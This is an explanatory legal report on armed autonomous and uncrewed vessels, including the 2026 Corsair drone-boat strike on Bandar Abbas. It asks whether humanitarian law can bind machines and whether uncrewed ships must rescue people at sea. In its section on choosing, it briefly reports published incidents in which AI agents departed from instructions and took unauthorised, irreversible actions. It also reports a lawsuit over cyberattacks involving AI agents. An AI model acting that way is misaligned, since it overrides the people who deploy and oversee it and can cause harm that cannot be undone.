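# Autonomous systems that use force against vessels and people: can the law bind them, and can its limits be built in?

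## What are these systems, and which laws apply when they use force?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. Sea mines fit this definition, as do newer weapons such as armed drones and uncrewed boats whose software can distinguish one kind of object from another. Can the law that protects human life bind such machines, and how much of that law can engineers build into them as limits they cannot cross?

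Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), the treaty's 128 member states agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Apart from special rules on mines, no treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class, so they fall under the same law as force of any kind.

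### What counts as autonomous

The definition above comes, in substance, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to protect people in war and promote the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, also describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or a magnetic signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match its target profile, a general pattern such as the radar signature, speed and direction of one type of military vehicle. So the person who activates it does not choose the particular object or person it hits, and will probably not know in advance exactly when or where it will strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence,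 since even a crude fuse can work this way.

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ. The UN working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The word "identify" might exclude a mine that explodes on contact, since it hardly identifies anything, whereas the ICRC's definition includes mines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, even claims that no one can agree on what the term means. Still, both the ICRC's wording and the UN draft require that the machine select the target and engage it, which excludes much of what people loosely call autonomous.

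It excludes remote control, where a person picks the target and steers or fires through a radio link. The US Navy tried this in August 1944, during the landings in southern France. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) describes 54 converted landing craft, each carrying four tons of TNT. Operators on 27 control vessels were to drive them into the obstacles off the beaches. Near one beach most of the boats malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly ships. A runaway boat is out of human control, but it is not an autonomous weapon system, because nothing on board selects a target.

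Autonomous navigation means that software steers the vessel. Two prototype boats that the US Marine Corps received in December 2025 can follow the international rules for avoiding collisions by themselves, according to Baird Maritime's *Vessel Review*. A boat could cross an ocean this way while a person ashore makes every decision about force. Similarly, the ICRC does not class a missile as an autonomous weapon system just because it homes in on a target that someone has already chosen.

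Some software only advises. It might rank radar contacts by how threatening they look and recommend one for attack, and an officer then gives the order or refuses. The ICRC leaves these "decision support systems" outside its definition too. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds adds very little to the decision, but still gives the order.

### Three systems, and who controls them

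Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun used as a last defence against missiles. A radar finds an incoming object, a computer checks its speed and course against a target profile, and the gun fires if they match. The missile may be seconds away, which is too little time for a sailor to aim. The ICRC lists these guns among the weapons that are autonomous or have an autonomous mode. Human operators supervise them and can cancel or suspend an attack, though they may have too little time to do so effectively.

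Once a typical sea mine is laid, contact with a ship's hull or the ship's noise, magnetism or pressure wave can set it off, and nobody can step in to stop it. People decide beforehand where to lay the mine, which signal will fire it and, in some designs, when it will switch itself off. The crew that laid it may be hundreds of miles away when a ship arrives, and the ship may not be one they meant to attack.

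The Corsair is harder to classify. It is a 24-foot uncrewed vessel made by the Texas company Saronic. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) lists a range of over 1,000 nautical miles, a payload of 1,000 pounds and a speed of 35 knots. On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs loaded with explosives hit Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas, on the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, announced the attack in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) and called it the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. That is true if the boats of 1944 are not counted. *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (Naval News, 2026) identified the target as a docked midget submarine. A month before the attack, a Corsair had picked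 up two American airmen from the sea after their helicopter crashed.

Press reports called the Corsair an autonomous weapon, but it is not public whether it acted as one that night. CENTCOM's statement did not specify who or what controlled the boats, and the rest of the published evidence concerns the type of boat rather than the raid. gCaptain (2026) reports that a Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision. Hindustan Times' *What are Corsair sea drones?* distinguishes remote, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous sea drones, mostly by how they are steered, and does not specify who picks the target. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, advertises the boat in *Production Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary sUSV* as needing "minimal human intervention", without specifying who fires.

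Sandboxx (2026) comes closest to an answer. It states, without giving a source, that a person can make some decisions over a two-way data link, "like employing munitions when armed". If so, the Corsair would fall outside the definition whenever that person chooses the target. But Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the boat's software can keep it operating when communications and satellite navigation fail, which leaves no link for anyone to use. Saronic (2025) advertises a control system that lets one operator run missions for several boats at once, so even a supervised Corsair may get only part of one person's attention.

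The video of the raid includes pictures from a camera on one of the boats during the final approach (The Aviationist, 2026). Because that boat then exploded, the pictures almost certainly left it over a data link, so somebody may have been able to watch the approach live. The footage does not show whether anybody steered the boat or could have called it off.

The target is a better clue, because a submarine under repair in a known harbour does not move. A planner could have chosen it days before and loaded its position into the boats, which would then have found their own way to it, roughly as a cruise missile does. Under the ICRC's definition, such boats would not be autonomous weapon systems, because a person chose the target. Either this or remote piloting seems the most likely explanation. No public evidence suggests that the boats' software selected the target, but none rules it out.

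A vessel's autonomy could also change from one mission to the next. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the US Navy plans to use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what a unit, crewed or not, may do independently. A buyer's catalogue cannot show which level a commander set for a given mission.

### Three bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. The raid on Bandar Abbas falls under IHL because the United States and Iran had been attacking each other since February 2026 (DefenseScoop, *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran*, 2026) and President Trump had declared the April ceasefire over. The UN Charter governs whether a state was entitled to start or resume the fighting, but IHL binds both sides whether or not it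 was.

Four ideas from international humanitarian law come up often. Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, such as an enemy submarine, and not at a fishing boat at the next pier. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it doesn't limit deaths among enemy sailors. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, such as attacking when the dockyard is empty. A person is hors de combat, or "out of the fight", through surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or shipwreck, and attackers may not target them as long as they refrain from further fighting.

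Law-enforcement rules apply to force used outside the fighting of an armed conflict. They draw on human rights law, above all the right to life, and on the law of the sea. Unlike IHL, they presume against force. An officer may use force only when milder means will not work, may use no more than the threat requires, and may kill intentionally only when nothing else will protect a life. Proportionality here means that the force must fit the threat, and it takes account of harm to the suspect, whereas the IHL rule does not count harm to enemy combatants. Law-enforcement rules still apply to policing in wartime, such as a navy's arrest of smugglers, and the ICRC recognises that law-enforcement operations also take place during armed conflicts.

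Before any force is used, the law of the sea, much of it in a 1982 UN convention, determines which state may act against which vessel, and where. A coastal state has wide powers near its shore that shrink with distance. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, with a few exceptions such as piracy. This law still applies in wartime, but the law of naval warfare then gives the warring states extra powers, such as blockade. The United States announced the return of its blockade of Iran the day after the Corsair strike.

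Suppose a crewless boat fires on a fast motorboat and kills the four men aboard as they speed away. If the men are sailors of an enemy navy in wartime, the shot can be lawful, because IHL permits attacks on retreating combatants without warning. If they are smugglers in peacetime who threaten nobody's life, the same shot is unlawful. If the motorboat flies a foreign flag on the high seas and there is no recognised ground for stopping it, the state operating the crewless boat breaks the law of the sea by forcing it to stop, even if nobody is harmed. The law is sometimes stricter in war than in peacetime. For example, police may fire tear gas at rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare.

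The radar and camera readings could be nearly identical in all the motorboat cases. The cases differ in whether a war exists, whom the four men work for, which state's flag the boat is entitled to fly, and where the boat is. Of these, a boat's instruments directly measure only the position. People have to supply the rest, or at least decide what will count as evidence of it.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the scope of the experts' final text at the Geneva talks was narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A treaty with that scope might not cover a police boat's weapons, which would remain under the general rules that apply now.

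### A duty and a constraint

A legal duty binds a person, state or other entity, which answers for any breach. According to the ICRC, human commanders and combatants must fulfil the IHL duties that govern attacks, however much of the technical work machines do. A hard constraint is a limit that designers build into a machine and intend it never to cross, even if crossing it would help the mission. The constraint is not owed to anyone and cannot be held responsible if it fails.

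Suppose a navy wants a boat that cannot fire outside a set area. Before the mission, an operator draws a polygon on a chart. Saronic has demonstrated something that looks similar, but the polygon Janes describes sets the area in which a Corsair searches for anything it can find and does not limit a weapon. On the imagined boat, a separate circuit compares the satellite position with the polygon and cuts power to the gun whenever the boat is outside. A gun just inside the line can still hit something well beyond it, so the designers have to decide whether "outside" refers to the boat or to the place where its shots land, which is harder to check.

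If a fishing boat drifts into the polygon and the armed boat fires on it, the constraint has held, but the commander may still have breached the duty to take precautions by activating the weapon in waters where fishing boats come and go.

Or suppose that an enemy transmits false satellite signals (spoofing), which the ICRC lists among the dangers of using these weapons in war. The computed position falls inside the polygon, so the gun has power, and the boat fires ten miles outside its area. This time the constraint failed, but whether anyone also breached a duty depends on facts about people, such as whether the commander knew that spoofing was common in those waters and what precautions were feasible.

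The polygon still matters legally. The ICRC holds that, before activating a weapon, a commander must assess whether every strike it might make would comply with IHL, throughout the area and period in which it is active. A smaller area leaves fewer possible strikes to assess.

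## Can a machine owe a legal duty?

Governments have so far said that a machine cannot owe a legal duty. In December 2025 the working draft of the UN expert group in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS) stated that international humanitarian law imposes obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". A later paragraph drew the practical consequence that states and people stay responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapon systems, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

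The group had agreed on these words only provisionally, and it changed the draft a good deal before adopting it in September 2026. On 3 September its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the main changes in a new version, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a reference to technology, apparently the statement that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", which in December was directly above the sentence about machines. He announced no change to that sentence. Armenia's delegate welcomed that the new version kept human responsibility and accountability.

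The group adopted the report by consensus the following night. The next week, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the report's contents. Human Rights Watch did not include the sentence about machines among the several things it said states had cut from the text. But none of these accounts includes the sentence itself, so they are better evidence that the idea survived than that the exact words did.

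The exact wording matters little because the adopted text is non-binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported. Türkiye's delegate also put on record, in a United Nations transcript of the last day, that the text neither creates new legal obligations nor alters existing ones. The sentence describes law that existed before the group met.

The US Department of Defense takes the same view in section 6.5.9.3 of its *Law of War Manual*, the legal guide for American forces. It says that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, not weapons, and that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation anyway. The department accepts that a weapon might make factual determinations, such as which object matches its target profile, but says the legal determinations remain with the people who use it.

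The view that the law binds people and not machines suits governments that disagree about almost everything else in the talks. At the September meeting, Russia held that existing law fully covers these weapons and saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, while Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol because humans "must always remain in control". On this view, Russia can argue that the law already binds everyone it needs to, and Austria can argue that somebody should now spell out what those people have to do.

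### Understanding, choosing and answering

The ICRC bases its argument on the existing rules, some of which specify whom they bind. Part of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC also points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL takes effect only through what human beings decide and do. It concludes that a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for it. The ICRC disagrees with some supporters of these weapons, who describe the machine as making a "decision". It holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

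This is good evidence about whom the law binds today, but it doesn't show that the law could never bind a machine. The American lawyers' remark about inanimate objects amounts to that stronger claim, which needs an argument about duties in general. A common argument is roughly that duties exist to guide conduct, and a duty can guide only someone who understands it and can choose whether to comply. A legal duty differs from good advice because whoever has the duty answers for a breach. On this view, a machine doesn't understand, choose or answer for a breach, so it cannot be a duty-bearer, the entity that a legal rule obliges.

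The law forbids attacking shipwrecked sailors, for example. A gunnery officer knows what a shipwrecked sailor is, can hold her fire even if a superior orders her to shoot, and may face a court martial if she shoots. None of this is true of a sea mine or a warship's close-in gun. But those are easy cases, and the argument is much older than software that can read.

The argument that a machine cannot owe a legal duty has weakened most on the point of understanding. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can read the rule on shipwrecked sailors, apply it to a case described to them and give reasons for the result. Philosophers disagree about whether this is real understanding. In law, it usually matters only whether the rule affects conduct in the right way, and such a system passes at least part of that test.

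Applying the rule to a written description such as "a man clinging to wreckage" is the easier part, because somebody has already looked at the sea and recognised a man, some wreckage and no weapon. The boat's camera supplies only an image, perhaps taken at night and in heavy spray. The ICRC argues that no quantitative formula can fully capture the context and values that determine whether a person is a combatant or an object is a military objective. The UN human rights office has raised similar doubts about machines making complex legal assessments, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Hughes (2020), in the doctoral law thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, went further and described "the inability of machines to ever make such decisions". "Ever" was a bold claim in 2020 and seems bolder now. The better objection is about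 reliability, since a system that applies the rule correctly to most written cases may still misread the scene in front of it.

Whether a machine can choose is harder to judge. AI agents, which take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one, can follow a rule or break it, unlike a contact mine. They sometimes depart from their instructions, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) refers to published incidents in which agents took unauthorised and irreversible actions.

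Whether this amounts to choosing is a separate question. When a parliament changes the law, a soldier can act on the change as soon as she hears about it from any source, partly because she fears punishment and, ideally, partly because she thinks she should obey the law. A boat with fixed software will behave as it did before until an engineer updates it. An agent that can look up legal texts is somewhere in between. It might find the new law without help, but it will give the law weight only if its developers successfully trained or instructed it to.

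The argument is strongest when it comes to answering for a breach. Courts order people to pay compensation, fine them or send them to prison. An AI system owns nothing and has no liberty to lose. Its owner can delete or retrain it, which may prevent another breach, but this compensates nobody and is closer to repair than to punishment. It is also unclear what a court would punish, since the same software might be running on fifty boats when only one of them fired.

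When software misbehaves, courts have looked for a person or company to hold responsible. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), one of the cases that Blycha and colleagues collect, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither case is about war, but both show that claimants and courts turn to the company when they want money or a change in behaviour.

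A parliament could give a machine some means of answering for a breach of duty. Companies have no minds or bodies, but they owe duties because the law treats them as legal persons that can own property and stand trial. A law could in principle give an armed boat a registered name, a bank account and compulsory insurance.

Making the boat a legal person would seem to add little, because a victim can already claim against the owner, and a compulsory fund could cover cases in which the owner is unknown or cannot pay. It could also let an owner place the riskiest machine in a legal person with very few assets, and victims might then be unable to claim against the owner. A state that did this with a weapon would be trying to transfer responsibility to a machine, which the December draft ruled out. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company has directors and staff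 who read the law and can change what the company does, while an armed boat with its own assets would have no such people.

### Duties without legal personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them any rights. The article considers agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and warns that they might carry out illegal orders that a human subordinate would refuse. It therefore argues that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the person the agent works for wants them done.

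The attraction of placing a legal duty on the agent is that it would give engineers a clear standard to design for. Many laws prohibit acts by persons. If an agent does the prohibited thing and no person intended it, it may be unclear whether anyone has broken the law, and engineers then lack such a standard. Unlike the remark about inanimate objects, the proposal also accounts for the progress in reading and applying rules.

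Giving an agent legal duties doesn't settle who answers for a breach. The agent has nothing to pay with, so liability has to fall on the people who built or deployed it. The agent's duty then works much like a product standard that those people have to meet. That standard might still be valuable, since an agent that reliably refused to help plan an attack on a hospital would protect the patients whether or not the rule it followed counted as a legal duty.

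The proposal has limited application to weapons, because a boat that matches radar signatures against a target profile cannot consult the Geneva Conventions. An AI agent ashore that helps a staff officer assign targets to twenty boats perhaps could consult them, and if it refused to help, it would do so before any boat had left the harbour.

The registration scheme of Blycha and colleagues leaves the duties with people and tries to make those people easy to find. They define AI agents broadly enough to include autonomous drones and autonomous weapon systems. They argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or under what legal authority it acted. So a public register would list each AI system as a "legal object" attached to one or more identified legal persons. Each system would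 also have a set of machine-readable legal terms, tied to it by cryptography, and software would check each of its acts against those terms at the time. Whoever had granted the authority could revoke it. For defence, the scheme includes an "Accountable Officer" and treats the mission plan as one of these sets of terms.

The paper's framework treats the machine as a legal object, which has no duties, so it is consistent with the rule that only persons and states have them. The framework might well help after an accident between two commercial drones, when each operator claims that the other's machine caused it. In war it would work only for those who took part. A government that wants to deny an attack will not register the boat that carried it out, and an enemy has no reason to join. The paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits and empirical validation among its open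 questions.

Hughes starts from a different observation, that autonomous weapon systems "act as both weapons and fighters in combat". He treats the weapon as the legal agent of the people who control it, so that they act through it and the existing rules apply to those people, and he doesn't give the weapon a fighter's duties. In law, an agent is normally a person who acts for another and owes duties too. When an American court in Mobley v Workday (2024) allowed a claim that an AI screening vendor had acted as an employer's agent, the alleged agent was the vendor and not its software. Hughes's weapon would be an agent only in the sense that its acts count as somebody else's.

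His observation does point to a real loss, though. On a crewed patrol boat, the captain, the gunner and perhaps a lookout all owe duties under IHL, and any of them might refuse to fire on men in the water. An uncrewed vessel that selects its own targets removes all of them. The people ashore still have duties, but fewer people could refuse, and none of those who remain is looking at the men.

### The ship as offender

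Admiralty law, the law of ships and shipping, seems to offer a precedent for placing legal duties on things. In 1840 the captain of the Malek Adhel, an armed merchant brig from New York, stopped and attacked several ships in the Atlantic without the owners' knowledge. The US government asked the courts to confiscate the brig under an act of Congress against piracy. In 1844 the Supreme Court agreed, though the owners got their cargo back. Justice Story treated the vessel as the offender, regardless of what its owners had done.

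Such a case is an action in rem, meaning against the thing. A court arrests the ship, decides the claim and, if the claim succeeds, confiscates the ship or has it sold to pay the claimant. Story justified this by necessity. The captain may have fled and the owners may live across an ocean, but the ship is in the harbour, and seizing it may be the only adequate way to suppress the wrong or compensate the victims. Owners who can lose a ship through a captain's crimes also have a good reason to choose captains carefully.

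So the law can attach the consequences of a wrong to an object whether or not the object has a mind. It could probably do the same with a privately owned uncrewed vessel. If a survey boat with nobody on board runs down a yacht, a court can arrest the boat and sell it in much the same way.

The threat of confiscation influenced owners and captains. Nobody expected the brig Malek Adhel to know the law of piracy, or other ships to learn from her confiscation. Justice Story quoted an earlier opinion in which Chief Justice Marshall granted that inanimate matter can commit no offence, but answered that a crew puts a ship in motion and that she acts through her master, the captain in charge. The ship's guilt therefore depended on the people on board, and an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board. Its software might take the master's place in the argument, but this would still require showing that software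 can break a rule.

The remedy is also weakest for the systems most relevant to this report. State immunity generally prevents foreign courts from arresting naval vessels, and a Corsair that has exploded against a pier has no sale value.

### What people and states have to ensure

If the law binds only people and states, nobody can defend an unlawful strike by saying the machine did it. The question is then whether the right people made sure beforehand that the machine's conduct would meet the rule. The ICRC derives this requirement from the general duty to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Parties to a conflict must determine whether a weapon can be used lawfully, then ensure that their forces use it lawfully.

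Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon system begins, and so about when this duty applies. In the ICRC's view, each engagement is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment at which a human can assess it. The treaty rules on mines provide a precedent, since laying a mine triggers several rules that usually apply to attacks. Suppose a commander activates an armed boat on Monday and it strikes on Thursday. On the ICRC's view, her judgement on Monday has to cover Thursday as well, including changes she could reasonably foresee, such as the return of the fishing fleet after a storm. If the attack began only when the boat selected its target, no one who bears the duty would be making a decision at that moment.

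Hughes describes four layers of control over the weapon. Politicians decide whether to fight with such systems at all, reviewers approve them for particular situations, developers determine how they recognise targets and civilians, and commanders decide how to use them in an attack. If everyone in these layers applies the law correctly, he argues, the machine can act only lawfully. But this depends on each group knowing what the others assumed. For example, developers may have tested the recognition software only in daylight, and a commander who has never seen the test report may send the boat out at night.

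Even if everyone takes reasonable care, the boat may still sink a ferry. The law tolerates some honest mistakes by human fighters, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a breach. A court can ask a gunner what she saw and decide whether her mistake was reasonable, but with a machine it has to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the machine in those waters, at that hour, given what people knew about its errors. Under the ICRC's standard that every possible strike must comply with the law, a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do should not activate it.

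Unpredictability is a weak defence in civil law too. Blycha and colleagues explain that a defendant in a negligence case needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. Published incidents have shown that AI agents exceed their instructions, so deployers now know, or ought to know, about that kind of harm.

States still disagree about how much control these duties require. Türkiye's delegate told the United Nations meeting that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon. The United States wanted flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text, according to The Straits Times. Both positions are compatible with the view that machines owe no legal duties. They would let a person make most of the legal judgements before the mission and few during it.

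That approach works less well for rules that depend on someone being present. Much of the law of the sea relies on the master, who is supposed to be on board, see what is happening and give orders. On an uncrewed vessel, lawyers first have to work out who, if anyone, the master is.

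## Must a vessel with no crew rescue people in the water?

The duty to save people in danger at sea is one of the rules that rely on a master. It also differs from most of the law on force, because nobody can comply with it by doing nothing. A gunner who holds her fire obeys the ban on attacking shipwrecked sailors, but a master who sails past them breaks the duty to rescue. (Shooting at survivors, as American forces did in September 2025 after hitting a suspected drug boat, raises a question about the ban and not about rescue.)

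### Three treaty rules

Under the general rule in Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a flag state must require the master of any ship flying its flag to render assistance to any person "found at sea in danger of being lost" (paragraph 1(a)). It must also require a master who learns that people are in distress to go to their rescue "with all possible speed" (paragraph 1(b)). Halog, in *(No) Help in Sight?*, a legal paper from the German Aerospace Center, reads "assistance" as any contribution to saving someone. He reads "rescue" as more demanding, since it includes pulling people aboard, giving them food, water and medical treatment, and taking them to a place of safety.

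A master may refuse either duty if helping would seriously endanger the ship, the crew or the passengers. The duty to go to a rescue is also limited to what can reasonably be expected of the master. A ship several days away need not make the detour when others are much closer, though Halog thinks this might change if no other ship could come. The treaty attaches this second limit only to paragraph 1(b), so a master who comes across a man in the water may refuse to help him only if there is serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers.

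Regulation V/33 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, directly requires a ship's master to assist people in distress once the master hears of them. According to *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, the duty does not apply if circumstances make assistance unachievable, unreasonable or unnecessary.

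Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 applies in war and binds the "Parties to the conflict". After each engagement, they must promptly take "all possible measures" to find and pick up anyone who is shipwrecked, wounded or sick, and to search for the dead. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, explain that the duty begins once the local fighting has paused or ended. Unless there is a truce, a ship need not stop for survivors while enemy ships or aircraft nearby can still fight. According to the ICRC's commentary on the convention, which they quote, what is "possible" depends on the context. The party must decide in good faith, using the information reasonably available to its commanders and other organs. It need not accept a disproportionate risk to its sailors or ship.

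Warships clearly fall under Article 18, since they do much of the fighting at sea. The wording of Article 98 also covers them, because it refers to a ship flying the state's flag and makes no exception for navies. SOLAS generally exempts warships from the chapter that contains the distress rule, and only encourages states to have them follow it where that is reasonable. This exemption probably matters little, because the duty to assist is also customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States has not ratified UNCLOS but accepts many of the treaty's provisions as custom.

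The duty to rescue dates back to at least 1910, when a salvage treaty required every master to help anybody in danger of being lost at sea, "even though an enemy". In the Cap Anamur case, an Italian court considered Article 98 so fundamental that two states could not agree to set it aside.

### A ship without a master

It is unclear whether an uncrewed boat is legally a ship. UNCLOS defines neither "ship" nor "vessel". The international collision rules define a vessel as any watercraft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water, which seems to include a Corsair. In 2002 a Canadian federal court held, in a case about an uncrewed submersible, that a craft can be a vessel with nobody on board. Britain registered 23 uncrewed systems as vessels in 2021. Under the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook, such systems can operate independently as ships. Fletcher and colleagues, who collected these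 examples from five allied countries, conclude that there is not yet enough agreement for a definition in customary law.

Governments have a reason to call these boats ships, because ships have rights such as innocent passage through another state's coastal waters. A state that claims those rights for its boats will struggle to argue that the duties of ships don't apply to them. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the United States takes the position that having no crew does not remove a vessel's duty to render assistance.

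If the boat is a ship, Article 98 still requires somebody to act as its master. The obvious candidate is the remote operator, but Fletcher and colleagues find no clear statement in international law that a remote operator counts as a master. They think a state could argue that the operator does count where he or she can take some action to help. The operator would then have to decide how much assistance to offer, as a captain does now.

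This works well enough when one person steers one boat. But an operator supervising six boats may be looking at another screen when a liferaft appears on one boat's camera as an orange shape for three seconds. A captain on the bridge would probably have seen it. If the radio link is down and the software is steering, nobody sees the raft or receives the distress call that triggers the duty to go to the rescue.

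Article 98 probably still applies to a boat without a master, because it binds the flag state first. The state must require the master to assist people in danger at sea, so a state that sends out a ship and gives nobody the master's job seems to have failed to comply. Article 18 doesn't mention a master, and the ICRC's commentary applies it to the parties "as a whole", so a navy remains bound however it crews its boats.

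The absence of a crew also narrows one of the excuses. Serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers releases a master from the duty to rescue in Article 98, but an uncrewed boat has no crew or passengers, so only danger to the boat itself can count. A court might well require more of that danger before excusing a failure to rescue, since only a machine would be lost. ABC7 Los Angeles' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026) reported a market research firm's estimate that one such boat, the Corsair, is worth about $1.2 million.

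### What help could it give?

Some lawyers argue that nobody can reasonably expect a rescue from a ship with no people to carry it out and no food, water or toilets on board. Halog answers that designers could fit devices that let people climb aboard from the water, and set aside an emergency space with food, water and basic medical supplies. The ship could then carry the survivors to shore, as a crewed one would. Halog accepts that the ship could not give active medical care. He doesn't discuss people too weak to climb, who may need help most.

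Halog argues that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare. Otherwise, a master who carries no rescue equipment and has trained nobody would always be "unable" to help, and the rule would achieve nothing. States have to interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose, so he concludes that a flag state breaches Article 98 if it makes no preparations at all. He regards the objection about capability as mostly about cost.

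Halog finds support in a draft safety code for autonomous ships by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The draft called for a rescue plan for each ship and its remote operation centre, which the master could use to help people in distress. It also called for rescue equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for survivors until they reach a place of safety, and a way for them to talk to the operation centre. Halog infers that the IMO would not consider it enough for a ship to transmit a distress signal.

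Under a less demanding British industry code, operators should "make best endeavours to inform the appropriate search and rescue authorities", according to Fletcher and colleagues. Each code could be sensible for a different kind of vessel. The draft IMO code was written with merchant shipping in mind. A cargo ship has space for a ladder, a heated compartment and a radio, and for such a ship Halog is probably right that the obstacle is money. But a 24-foot boat has nowhere to shelter twenty people, however much its owner spends.

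### Should navies build rescue into their boats?

Sparrow and colleagues worry about a loophole in Article 18. "All possible measures" may in practice mean no measures if the only vessels near the survivors are machines that cannot help. A navy that replaces crewed ships with such machines protects its own sailors but leaves enemy and neutral sailors with less hope of rescue. It does not break the rule, because no measures were possible.

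They think this would destroy something valuable. Anyone who goes to sea might one day need rescuing, while most ships rarely have to rescue anybody, so sailors on all sides benefit from the practice with little burden. Once a warship has sunk, letting the survivors die does little to help win the war. Rescue also lets families learn what happened to their relatives, and it recognises that an enemy sailor in the water has become, ethically, another human being in need.

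A captain who ignores survivors has some reason to fear that another captain will one day ignore her. The engineers who design uncrewed vessels work ashore, so they have no such fear and are the people least likely to benefit from a rescue function. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want other states to insist on rescue functions before the first few designs set everybody's expectations.

The best objection is that navies have used mines and torpedoes for more than a century, and hardly anyone has claimed that these weapons must be able to rescue the people they put in the water. If an armed uncrewed boat is simply another weapon, it's unclear why the law should require more of it. Article 18 requires the parties to the conflict to search for survivors, but it doesn't require them to search with the same equipment they used for the attack.

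Sparrow and colleagues reply that a mine or torpedo destroys itself when it hits, while many uncrewed vessels carry separate weapons and will still be there after an attack. Until recently, too, only a craft with a human commander on board could carry out a rescue, so nobody had reason to ask whether a weapon should be able to. This reply works for a patrol boat with a gun, but not for the three Corsairs that exploded at Bandar Abbas in July 2026, which were much closer to torpedoes. Sparrow and colleagues accept that a system that destroys itself cannot help with a rescue, and they limit their demand to vessels above a certain size that can operate for long periods.

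Navies could also object that rescue equipment makes a boat slower, heavier, more expensive and less reliable, and that stopping for survivors may reveal the boat's position. Sparrow and colleagues respond that the laws of war often make it harder to win, and that this alone is no argument against them. They add that a crewed ship may refuse a rescue mainly because its own people might die, a risk that an uncrewed ship doesn't face. The uncrewed ship's owner may still lose a useful military asset, and Sparrow and colleagues would allow an exception where that loss would put lives at risk.

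They suggest that the duty might fall on vessels rather than individuals, because individuals can do little at sea without the rest of the crew. An uncrewed vessel might then have the duty itself. This is the least convincing part of the article, since Article 18 obliges the parties and a vessel cannot answer for a breach. But the argument doesn't depend on it. They also defend a version in which the machine is only a tool, and the people using it need one that lets them do their own duty. They conclude, mainly on moral grounds, that designers ought to give larger vessels at least some capacity to help with rescues. They claim only "some force" for the view that Article 18 already requires this.

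### Submarines and the Dönitz judgment

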